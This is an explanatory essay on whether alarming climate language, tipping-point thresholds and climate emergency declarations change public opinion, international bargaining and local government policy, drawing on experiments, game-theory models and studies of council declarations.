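In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, the Atlantic circulation shuts down and the northern hemisphere freezes. Lowe and colleagues studied 404 people who went to see it. Nadeau and colleagues report that viewers became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act, as people who use alarming language to mobilise the public would predict. But Bellamy reports that viewers also came out thinking abrupt change was less likely and further away. One possible explanation is that the film made a real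 danger look like fiction. Follow-up studies of the film's effects gave inconsistent results.

The best evidence for the fatalism that Kopp and colleagues fear comes from a 2011 survey by Bellamy and Mike Hulme, the critic of climate metaphors. Some of the 287 people surveyed at the University of East Anglia associated tipping points with a strong narrative of helplessness, collapse and catastrophe. But the survey cannot show that hearing about tipping points made them fatalistic, because it did not compare them with similar people who had not heard about tipping points. When Formanski and colleagues made such a comparison, perceived efficacy did not fall.

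Journalists can also frame the same event as an opportunity. *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (Center for Media at Risk, 2026) describes how Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues worked with journalists from the Associated Press and the *Tampa Bay Times* to rewrite real climate headlines and opening sentences. People read a crisis version, an opportunity version or the original. The crisis version stressed disaster, urgency and severity, as in a headline about climate change threatening to destroy an Alaskan village. The opportunity framing appears to have made people feel better, more inclined to read and share the articles, and better able to remember their content.

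This gives editors a practical reason to try the hopeful version. It does not show that the crisis version did harm, because the hopeful version could do better even if both did some good. Wanting to share an article is also not the same as supporting a carbon tax. In a trial across 63 countries, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) found that the same messages affected belief, sharing and effortful action differently, so success on one does not reliably predict success on the others.

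Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they tried to make the future feel closer without thresholds or deadlines. They gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter that appeared to come from their own future child. Both letters increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. This bears directly on the assumption behind imminence framing, that people fail to act because the harm feels remote.

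Climate messages of every kind normally have small effects. Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects among supporters of both parties. None increased donations. Voelkel told Stanford Graduate School of Business that such messages "do not permanently fix the problem". A shift of 4 per cent on the German risk scale would be about a quarter of a point, which is within the margin of error of the Formanski experiment. An experiment of that size might therefore fail to detect an effect even if threshold warnings were as persuasive as the best standard messages.

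It is therefore unproven that alarming language mobilises people even slightly, and it probably does not mobilise them strongly. If replacing "change" with "emergency" had a large effect, Feldman and Hart or Goldwert and colleagues should have seen it. The evidence that alarm paralyses people is even weaker, because the experiments that measured hope or efficacy across whole samples found no drop from the stronger wording. The best support for paralysis is the small loss of credibility for "emergency", the doubts in Bellamy's survey and the hierarchical subgroup in Taiwan. Overall, these researchers found that wording affects audiences far less than either claim assumes.

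If the wording hardly changes what people support, writers lose little by choosing the most accurate phrase. That weakens the argument for calling 1.5 °C a tipping point to get attention, and equally the argument for not mentioning real thresholds in case people despair.

### Years of exposure, newsrooms and negotiators

Participants in these experiments had all heard about climate change before. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* reports two American experiments with 1,664 people in all, in which presenting climate policy as good for jobs, health or communities won no more support than presenting it as protection against climate risks. Its explanation is that participants arrive "pre-treated" by years of competing claims, so one more paragraph does little. The same would apply to alarming language. According to Bindman (2021), in *The double-edged sword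 of catastrophe climate reporting*, British newspapers used "climate emergency" about twice a month between 2006 and 2018, and about 126 times a month by 2021. An experiment run in 2021 could measure the effect of one more use of the phrase, but not the effect of all the earlier uses.

Years of repetition could build support for action, as Axios notes, or make some audiences stop paying attention. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, and they would struggle to separate the effect of the language from the effects of heatwaves, protests and elections that happened at the same time. Opinion polls cannot settle the question either, because they cannot show what people in Britain would have thought if their newspapers had kept to "climate change".

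Experimenters also give every participant a story to read, but in ordinary life an editor has to publish it first. Emergency language might have its main effect on editors, by persuading them to run more climate stories or put them on the front page. Bellamy counted articles that mentioned climate tipping points and found that coverage levelled off after 2007, then grew rapidly from around the time of the 2015 Paris conference. His count cannot show whether the phrase led editors to give climate change more space or simply replaced other phrases in articles they would have run anyway. If it did lead to more space, it could have mattered a great deal even if it had no effect on the average reader.

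An average effect can also hide a change among activists. If the word "emergency" raised the share of people who would join a protest from 3 to 4 per cent, the movement would grow by a third. But Feldman and Hart had fewer than 800 people for each term, usually too few to detect a difference of one percentage point. Someone who already goes to protests might also respond to "emergency" differently from a member of a survey panel, perhaps by treating it as a sign that others are ready to act. None of these studies tested that.

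Officials and negotiators are harder still to study, because there are few of them and they have little time for questionnaires. The closest attempt is *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points*, in which van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues measured how players' views of the risk changed during a role-playing game about tipping points. The players were scientists and representatives of campaign groups involved in climate negotiations. Unlike government negotiators, none of them had to defend a concession to a government at home. Their scores did not change significantly, possibly because they were already very concerned at the start. The researchers saw signs of greater concern in what the players said, and Formanski and colleagues report that tipping points came to feel less distant to them.

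## How a threshold changes bargaining between countries

A country pays the full cost of its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. Each country therefore does better by leaving the cuts to others (free riding), even though all would gain if every country made them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that fear of a catastrophic threshold could overcome the dilemma if countries knew where the threshold lay and stood to lose enough by crossing it, but that uncertainty about its location would normally bring the dilemma back.

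### A game with ten countries

Suppose ten countries will each lose 15 unless their contributions add up to 100, and each unit costs its giver 1. If the other nine give 10 each, the tenth can either give 10 or lose 15, so it gives 10. Nobody has to punish free riders, because a country that gives less brings the loss on itself.

The countries could also get stuck contributing nothing. If no other country contributes, one country would have to contribute 100 to avoid a loss of 15, so it contributes nothing either. This is a coordination game, in which every country prefers the same outcome and will contribute its share if it expects the others to contribute theirs. A treaty can create that expectation.

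Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A country that gives the unit gives up 1 and reduces its own expected loss by only 0.15, although the ten countries' combined expected loss falls by 1.5. Each country therefore does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten give nothing, the catastrophe is certain.

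With these numbers, complete safety would cost 150, exactly what the ten countries stand to lose, so they would only break even. If the range were 60 to 140 instead, they could gain 10 together by spending 140 to avoid losing 150. But each unit a country gave would still save it only about 0.19, so each would still give nothing.

If the range has width w, one unit saves its giver 15/w. That has to be at least as much as the unit costs, so cooperation holds only while

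15/w ≥ 1, or w ≤ 15

Countries can sustain cooperation if they know the threshold lies between 92.5 and 107.5, but not if the range is 90 to 110. With the wider range, a country that gave nothing would save its share of 11 and add only 8.25 to its expected loss.

The widest range that allows cooperation is each country's loss divided by the cost of a unit. If the countries divide the same total loss, this limit shrinks as their number grows. At a cost of 1 per unit, a hundred countries losing 1.5 each could cooperate only if the range were no wider than 1.5.

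Barrett's own model also includes the gradual damage that emission cuts prevent, and in that model even a known threshold may not be enough to secure the cuts needed to avoid it. In one of his examples, with 20 countries, the group gains from avoiding the threshold once each country stands to lose 50 from crossing it. But self-interest sustains the necessary cuts only when each stands to lose about 420. Between those figures, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they know exactly where the threshold is.

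### What students did with the same choices

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) started this line of research with an experiment reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

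At a 90 per cent risk of loss, players who gave €2 a round would keep €20 each if their group reached the target, while players in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €4 each. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Many groups missed it narrowly, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so their players gave up money without removing the risk. Failures at the two lower risks are less surprising, because players in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep at least €20 each.

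Barrett blamed the failures at 90 per cent on a rule that players could not communicate. Real negotiators can communicate, so *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested a game in which players made non-binding proposals for the group's total and non-binding pledges of their own before they gave anything. The 400 students played in groups of ten and were not told that the game was about climate change. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. The cheap chips represented ordinary emission cuts, and the expensive ones represented the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

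In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. Ten groups played each version. The table shows average group totals.

| What was uncertain | Proposed | Pledged | Given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
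| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold led players to propose more and give about half as much. The theory predicts that they would give nothing, and they gave something mainly because the first ten chips were cheap. But if everyone in a group bought ten, the total would be only 100, the bottom of the threshold's range, and the group would still be certain to lose.

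Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then narrowed the range in steps. By their formula, cooperation should hold up to a width of 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. This differs slightly from the worked example because each chip also pays its buyer €0.05.

Players did change their behaviour near that line. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, only ten chips wider, every group failed, and so did every group at 135 to 165. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell more gradually, from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 80, 55 and 46 per cent as the range widened, and to 18 per cent at 100 to 200.

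The 2014 paper reports 500 students, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so the groups in those two conditions may be the same. If so, the evidence for a sharp dividing line comes from 30 new groups. That evidence is still fairly strong, because the theory had specified in advance where the line would be.

### Repeated talks and a late warning

These students made one decision, whereas governments meet every year and can see what the others have done. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money.

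Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132, much as an early-warning signal might arrive during real negotiations.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 per cent for those that faced the full range throughout. The wider warning left the chance at 38 per cent, while the narrower one raised it to 61 per cent, and contributions in the second half of the game rose significantly. Only ten groups played each version, so the improvement in safety could still be due to chance. If each player in the narrower version had given about $2 more, the average group would have been completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave enough.

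Groups facing the full range cooperated nearly as well as they could, although Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty undermines cooperation. These groups gave $101 in total on average, when self-interest alone would have produced about $11. By the researchers' calculation, the best total was about $107, which would have given a 44 per cent chance of escape. Beyond that point, extra safety cost more than it was worth, so most of the groups' remaining risk came from the game's design. Watching one another for ten rounds may have prevented much of the free riding that Barrett's theory predicts. Contributions did fall as the rounds passed, so this might not have lasted in a longer game.

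Hurlstone and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold's value. Governments should not treat those percentages as a target, because the uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on what its members stand to lose, what contributions cost and how often they meet. The students who failed in 2014, when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, knew it to within about 7 per cent either way, while the Australians gave more when they knew theirs only to within 10 per cent.

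### From student groups to states

Countries differ in wealth and in how much a catastrophe would hurt them. In the worked example with a known threshold of 100, a country that would lose only 5 will not pay 10 to prevent it. The others can cover for up to three such countries, because seven countries would each pay 14.3 to avoid losing 15. With a fourth, the remaining six would each have to pay 16.7, which is more than they would lose, so the agreement fails.

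Experiments also find that players with unequal resources divide the effort unfairly. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players began with between €20 and €60. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. Communication can help here too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three players in each group of six had to give the maximum for three rounds, while the other three gave nothing and so became relatively rich. The rich players continued to give much less after that. But when players could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups avoided catastrophe far more often.

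Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Barrett used numbers from Milinski and colleagues' game to show how a known threshold could let a treaty enforce itself. Six countries each have €40 and agree to give €20. If one leaves, the other five cut their total to €84, and the leaver must pay the missing €36 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Either way it can expect to keep only €4, instead of the €20 it would have kept under the treaty. The threat works because everyone knows that €120 is exactly enough, and without a known threshold the remaining countries cannot push a leaver into paying.

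Barrett doubts that repeated talks would remove this obstacle. Countries could threaten to stop cutting emissions if one of them cheated, but they would harm themselves by carrying out the threat and would probably prefer to renegotiate. The Australian results suggest that he may be too pessimistic about groups of six people who can see every contribution. A treaty among nearly 200 governments, whose emissions take years to measure, is much closer to the case he describes.

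Negotiators may also misunderstand what kind of limit they are discussing. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord attributed its 2 °C goal to "the scientific view", although science had not identified a threshold there. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a limit chosen by politicians would not deter anyone. Kopp and colleagues cite Milkoreit's 2019 finding of confusion between negotiated limits and tipping points, which suggests that some participants in the talks came to see the limits as physical. *Science and Climate Change Diplomacy* (Milkoreit 2015) traced difficulties in climate diplomacy to cognitive limits and called for a new approach to science communication.

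In the model, countries act on what they believe, so a shared but mistaken belief in a threshold could support cooperation as well as a real threshold could. Such a belief does not seem to have done so in practice, since governments have pledged less than their own goals require. That may be because a negotiator who believes in the threshold also needs to think that other governments believe in it before cooperating. However, the shortfall is weak evidence for Barrett's theory, because a prisoner's dilemma with no threshold would also produce it.

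Mistaking 1.5 °C for a physical threshold could also do harm later. In the game with a known threshold, a country gives 10 only if it expects the total to reach 100. If it expects the total to stop at 80, its best choice is to give nothing. A negotiator who makes this mistake could similarly see no reason for further cuts once the planet has passed 1.5 °C.

### What a warning would have to change

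A warning can raise governments' estimates of the damage or narrow the range in which they place the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, doubling each country's loss from 15 to 30 would change nothing, because each unit a country contributed would reduce its expected loss by 0.30 and still cost it 1. A warning of greater damage would help the negotiations only if it persuaded every country that its loss would be 100, nearly seven times as large. If the loss stayed at 15, narrowing the range would help only if its width fell from 100 to 15.

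Research on thresholds is far from that precise, especially for the AMOC. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news and research organisation, that uncertainty about thresholds can never fall to near zero. Early-warning signals might reduce it, but they would be most precise when little time was left to act.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing only gradual damage. Talk of dangerous climate change may therefore have led to larger emissions cuts than talk of gradual warming would have.

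That gives some support to *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit, 2023), which calls for making the prevention of tipping the core goal of a global governance framework. But the students in 2012 proposed their highest totals when the threshold was uncertain, then gave about half of what they had proposed. Governments might also adopt such a goal without making the cuts it requires.

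Governments can change the incentives without reducing uncertainty about the threshold. If technology brought the cost of a unit below 0.15, countries could sustain cooperation even with a threshold range of 50 to 150. Governments can also penalise free riders. With a range of 60 to 140, complete safety costs each country 14, and a country that contributes nothing gains about 11.4 after allowing for the extra risk. A trade penalty of 12 would outweigh that gain, provided the other countries took part and were willing to impose it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used this approach by restricting trade in controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined.

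## What governments do when they declare a climate emergency

A council can declare a climate emergency with a single vote, whereas a climate treaty works only if many governments act together. Small public bodies made the first declarations and still make most of them. A declaration has very little legal force of its own, so a government's commitments depend on the clauses it attaches.

### How the declarations spread

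In May 2016 Australian campaigners launched a petition asking every parliament and council in the country to declare a climate emergency, arguing that wartime mobilisations had shown how quickly a country can restructure its economy. The text is still on the campaign's website, Climate Emergency Declaration. Darebin council declared one that December, but few others followed. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) counted three local declarations by the end of 2017 and 26 by the end of 2018.

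Bristol made one of the 26 declarations, in November 2018. Its mayor urged other British councils to put pressure on central government by declaring emergencies too, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs. The worldwide total rose to 368 by June 2019 and 919 by December. The IPCC's report on 1.5 °C, the school strikes and the protests of Extinction Rebellion, a direct-action group, all came shortly before or during the increase, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

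On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons approved a non-binding motion to declare a climate emergency, proposed by Labour, then the main opposition party. The Scottish and Welsh governments had made their own declarations in the previous three days. The campaign now lists 18 national governments and the European Union. The most recent is Singapore, in February 2021.

The campaign's latest total is 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries, with more than a billion inhabitants. Most had already declared an emergency when *Local Net Zero Emissions Plans* (Bailey, 2021) cited a figure of 1,948 from the same website. Fewer than 420 have done so since, compared with almost 900 in 2019 alone. The total also depends on how joint declarations are counted. In June 2020, for example, 226 South Korean local governments issued a single declaration together.

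Declarations are concentrated in rich countries. In April 2020 Britain, Australia, Germany, Canada, the United States and Italy had 854 of the first 1,000 local declarations, and Britain alone had 445. A year later Bailey found none in Africa, despite its exposure to climate damage. Declarations therefore seem to reflect where the movement was strong more than where the danger is greatest.

### The clauses of a London motion

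Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of London's 32 borough councils declared a climate emergency. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, found the motions so alike that the councils may have used a template or copied Lambeth, the first borough to declare. A typical motion has these parts, in this order:

1. a statement that climate change is a problem
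2. a reference to the 1.5 °C limit, attributed to the IPCC
3. in some cases, the costs that climate change imposes on the borough
4. a list of what the borough has already done
5. an acknowledgement that national government and cities both have a role
6. the declaration of a climate emergency
7. new commitments, and a request to central government for resources

The second clause treats a limit that governments negotiated as if scientists had set it. The clause is also milder than the petition that started the movement, which said that 1.5 °C "is not a safe goal". The fourth clause is odd for an emergency declaration because it presents the council's response as a continuation of work already under way.

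Harvey-Scholes (2019), in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?*, read 237 British declarations and found that 67 per cent set a date for reaching zero or nearly zero carbon, most often 2030. About 89 per cent ordered an action plan or a report on what to do. Only 15 had neither a date nor a plan.

What a target date commits a council to depends on whose emissions it covers. A council's own buildings, vehicles and services generally account for less than 5 per cent of the emissions in its area. A target for the whole area therefore covers far more, most of it beyond the council's control. Merton put the share outside its direct control at 97.5 per cent. Greenwich set its 2030 target for the whole borough, while Westminster's covered only the council. Councils' limited control also explains why so many motions end by asking central government for help.

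Councils could set a target without making a declaration. Bromley refused to declare an emergency but adopted a net-zero target for 2029, earlier than every declaring borough except Tower Hamlets.

Only three of the 28 London declarations mentioned adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of warming. That is surprising, because the motions cited a danger to the borough, and the emission cuts they proposed would make almost no difference to its climate, while flood defences would directly protect residents. Howarth and colleagues point out that councils also have more control over adaptation.

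### Why councils declared, and what they promised

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues sorted 300 local declarations from 24 countries by the reasons they gave. A third cited international policy, such as the Paris Agreement. Another 24 per cent cited the council's own environmental record, often with evident pride, and 22 per cent cited pressure from citizens and environmental groups. Only 9 per cent mentioned local climate damage that had already happened, and 15 per cent gave no reason.

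In Villingen-Schwenningen, Germany, officials suggested that committing to the declaration "would not hurt". Many French towns linked their declarations to the yellow vest protests against rising fuel prices. Only 10 of the 300 declarations provided for funding, and only seven promised to move away from fossil fuels, for example by selling investments in them.

These figures look very different from the British ones:

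| What the declaration promised | Harvey-Scholes (237, Britain) | Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues (300, 24 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| A target | 67% | 9% |
| A plan | 89% | 19% |
| Work with local people and groups | 65% | 12% |
| Pressure on higher levels of government | 57% | 13% |

The two studies' categories do not match exactly, and British councils may have promised more, but differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Harvey-Scholes counted any declaration that ordered a plan or a report. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues counted a target only if it was specific to the city, and used press articles or minutes when the archive did not contain the full text. They also included every available declaration from countries with few of them, so their percentages do not represent all declarations worldwide, nearly half of which were British.

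To learn what had happened behind the texts, Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 academics, policy officials and campaigners, and identified four routes to a declaration in London:

- **From above, actively.** The Mayor of London had declared in December 2018, and party allegiances shaped which boroughs did the same.
- **From above, passively.** Councils run by other parties used a declaration to oppose the Conservative national government and draw attention to its inaction.
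- **From below.** Activists filled the public galleries, and many had close ties to the local Labour party.
- **From across.** Councils copied their neighbours, and some competed to be the greenest borough.

The interviewees mentioned grassroots pressure most often. They may have overstated it, since nearly a third of them came from civil society organisations. But the written declarations may understate it, because councils have a reason to present concessions to protesters as their own leadership. The party in control also mattered. All 24 boroughs led by Labour or the Liberal Democrats declared an emergency, but only four of the eight led by Conservatives did.

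Howarth and colleagues also found that a declaration could be a statement of intent, a political gesture or a way to stimulate local action, and was often more than one of these. One policy interviewee thought the intent "just simply can't be delivered" unless central government gave councils more power, direction and money.

### Motions, emergency powers and courts

In most countries, declaring an emergency over a wildfire or flood lets ministers make orders under an existing law, and officials can then evacuate a town or take over property. Stacey (2022), in *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*, examined 16 jurisdictions in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and found that none of their climate declarations gave officials powers like these. Most were statements by parliaments and councils, and no court had yet ruled on one. Even the motions that the campaign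 calls "binding" typically oblige a council only to start work on a plan and report back within three to six months.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US president who declares a national emergency can use special powers that Congress has placed in many other laws. The president must specify which of those powers the government will use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

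Some campaigners wanted President Biden to declare a climate emergency in this way, but he never did. Quartz reported that a declaration would put the United States alongside 18 other nations, but the comparison is misleading because most of those nations had passed motions that gave their governments no emergency powers.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump used the act to declare a national energy emergency instead. He ordered agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, and defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but not wind or solar. That April the Interior Department announced that environmental reviews that normally took one or two years would take 14 or 28 days.

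A court can also recognise an emergency. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an advisory opinion, requested by Chile and Colombia, on what states must do to protect human rights in the climate emergency. Unlike the energy order, which gave the American executive more freedom to act, the opinion gave governments more duties. It described the emergency in terms of the urgency of action, the severity of the effects and the complexity of the response, none of which requires the worst harm to be imminent. An advisory opinion does not bind a state as a judgment would, but national courts can rely on it.

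### Whether declarations count as securitisation

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues conclude that a climate emergency declaration is not evidence of securitisation, which requires an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. Only about 11 per cent of the declarations in their sample restricted what the council could do in future, for instance by creating a new committee or giving up fossil fuel investments, and none used the emergency to justify undemocratic action. Urgency was also largely missing from the texts. One campaigner in the London study said that councils have emergency funds and were not using them for the climate.

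The American energy order comes closer to securitisation, because it cited a threat to national security and set aside ordinary procedures. But it did not depend on persuading anyone at the time, since Congress had already granted the powers. Such a law lets a government take exceptional measures without first convincing people that the threat justifies them, which is the process securitisation describes. A council needs similar legal powers to take such measures, however alarming its declaration.

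Iceland has not declared a climate emergency, but in the autumn of 2025 its government brought the possible collapse of the AMOC, the system of Atlantic currents that keeps the country's climate fairly mild, before the National Security Council and classed it as a national security risk. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said it was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had come before the council as a possible existential threat. Ministries began to assess how a collapse would affect food, energy, infrastructure and shipping.

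Iceland's response meets about half the requirements for securitisation. The government named an existential threat and took it to a security body, but it responded with research and contingency planning, which are normal politics. The decision also makes sense without a reliable date or threshold for the collapse, just as a country can plan for a war it thinks unlikely. Kopp and colleagues asked what a public body would do differently if it took a tipping point seriously, and Iceland's preparations are one of the few concrete answers.

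### The case against emergency politics

Mike Hulme made the best-known case against declarations in his 2019 essay *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He warned that emergencies create "states of exception", in which governments may suspend rights and normal politics. But most of the essay is about a subtler danger, that emergencies lead governments to reduce policy to one number. Carbon emissions stand in for global temperature, temperature for local weather, and weather for human well-being, which depends on many other things. A government that pursues only that number could meet its target and still leave people worse off.

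He also argued that a single goal leaves politicians with nothing to trade, so decisions pass to experts and central authorities. If a policy has several aims, people who care about different ones can form a coalition and bargain over the details. Hulme would therefore put the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and reducing inequality, at the centre of any climate emergency.

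The texts partly support his view. The London motions were mostly about carbon and gave little attention to adaptation, but other declarations and plans had broader aims. Stacey reports that the British and New Zealand parliaments included the loss of species in their emergency declarations, and that Vancouver built its response around justice and equality. Auckland's plan, which young Māori helped write, aimed to improve social and cultural well-being as well as lower emissions, according to Stacey. None of these studies shows that a council neglected housing or public health because it had declared a climate emergency.

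*Climate Emergency Hazard*, a reply to Hulme in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that the risks he describes are serious but considers them worth taking. It argues that the world is unlikely to focus only on emissions for long, because climate policy involves millions of separate decisions. That is plausible for councils, which must keep providing services such as rubbish collection after they declare an emergency.

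Some writers have made proposals that give grounds for the fear that emergencies strengthen the executive. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) cites the scientist James Lovelock, who in 2009 called for suspending democracy to wage war on emissions. Critics whom Stacey discusses also point to the grim history of states of emergency, and Indigenous scholars worry that governments will use the climate emergency to impose "green" energy projects on Indigenous land.

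Stacey found only mild signs of such a shift. New Zealand's prime minister chaired a new group of climate ministers, and Toronto's declaration was largely a list of instructions to city staff. The rest of the response went mostly the other way:

- Britain and Scotland held citizens' assemblies, in which about 100 people deliberated on climate policy.
- Yukon, in northern Canada, set up a youth panel to advise on its climate plan.
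- London and Auckland based their climate plans on carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over a period.
- Scotland brought its proposed net-zero date forward from 2050 to 2045.

None of the 16 jurisdictions had used exceptional powers by the time Stacey wrote. Half of the London boroughs that declared an emergency went on to consult residents. The declarations may deserve little credit for these plans, many of which were already under way, but they cannot have done much damage to democracy either. Opponents in New Zealand objected on both grounds. One said that the motion would have "zero practical effect", and another that it would let the government tell people what car to drive.

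Hulme's fears fit the American energy emergency much better than any climate declaration in these studies. The energy emergency pursued one goal, gave the executive more power and cut short the reviews in which other interests could have a say. It differs from the council motions in the law behind it, so a country that passed a similar law for the climate would have to take his objection far more seriously.

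Hulme also found it "hard to see" how anyone could undeclare a climate emergency, since the carbon targets that might end it are decades away. But a council that declared an emergency by a simple vote can normally revoke it with another vote. Climate Emergency Declaration reports that some declarations met a backlash in 2025.

### Geoengineering as an emergency measure

Solar geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, would act far faster than emission cuts but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, describes its reputation as a "Plan B" that buys time if emission cuts fail. According to *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, the public has for years heard it described as a last-ditch response to a climate emergency.

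Future Earth's *Can declaring a climate emergency have unintended consequences?* warns that supporters of geoengineering could argue that emergencies call for desperate measures. A parliament that has declared a climate emergency might seem to have already accepted that there is one. Wilson and Orlove (2019), in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, reviewed research on decisions under time pressure and concluded that presenting climate change as urgent affects which options people consider, including geoengineering. They expect the size and direction of the effect to vary between people and organisations, so a declaration could also make some people more cautious.

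Calling something an emergency does not make an otherwise unlawful response legal. *'In case of emergency press here'* (Markusson, Ginn and colleagues, 2013) considers the rule of necessity in international law, which can excuse a state for an act that would otherwise break its obligations. The state has to show a "grave and imminent peril", which is difficult because scientists have limited ability to predict abrupt changes such as the tipping of an ice sheet or an ocean current.

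"Imminent" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. The collapse of an ice sheet over 2,000 years could in principle qualify, and it would leave time for cooling to work. But the government would have to prove that the ice would collapse without cooling, which is hard when estimates of the threshold differ widely. A faster system, such as a forest or a monsoon, might tip before a government could prove that it would.

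## What followed the declarations

A climate emergency declaration can lower emissions only if the council then writes a plan, funds it and carries it out. Researchers have studied the plans fairly closely. They know much less about how councils have funded them and carried them out, and hardly anything about whether emissions fell faster than they would have without the declarations. Since 2025 several English councils have withdrawn their declarations, which gives researchers a chance to see what else those councils drop.

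### Most councils in Victoria wrote a plan

The most detailed count comes from Victoria, the Australian state where the first council declared. By the end of 2022, 39 of its 79 councils had declared a climate emergency. Researchers examined all 39 in *Climate emergency declarations by local governments – what comes next?*, published in May 2025, and the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration summarises their results in *Beyond the words*. After declaring, 34 of the councils wrote a dedicated climate plan.

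That is a better record than early observers saw. When about 1,700 governments had declared, the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit reported that few had made action plans (*The local governments declaring a climate emergency*). Plans take time to write, which may explain much of the difference. Victoria's councils also had unusual support, since 38 of the 39 belonged to regional alliances that help members with climate work.

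The researchers then checked 38 plans for five dimensions they considered essential to "transformative" action. The plans focused mainly on cutting emissions and preparing for climate damage. Fewer gave equal weight to collaboration, biodiversity, Indigenous knowledge, or justice and equity. Thirty of the 38 referred to all five dimensions, but many references were brief, and a single one was enough to count, even without funding.

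Every council in the study had declared an emergency, so nobody can tell from it what the same councils would have written without one. The campaign therefore goes too far in calling the study a vindication.

Two related pieces of research compare Victorian councils that declared a climate emergency with those that did not. For the master's thesis *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy*, Hicks (2025) built a system called PALLM around the language model GPT-4. PALLM searches a council's policy documents for relevant passages and answers a fixed set of questions about them. Hicks first asked policymakers whether they agreed with its analyses of 11 councils' policies, judged the level of agreement satisfactory, and then ran it across the state. Declaring councils were more likely to have a recent policy devoted to climate, and paid more attention to urgency, priorities, equity and social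 justice.

*Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025), a journal article based on the same tool, covers more than 90 documents and finds more of a "climate emergency mode" in the policies of councils that declared an emergency. It concludes that declarations influence policy and go "beyond symbolic politics".

The comparison is useful, but it does not establish that much. A council that has declared an emergency will write about urgency in its next plan, so a test that looks for urgency partly measures the declaration. The recent, climate-specific policies are harder to dismiss as a change in wording. But councils that were keen to act on climate change may have been more likely both to declare an emergency and to write such policies.

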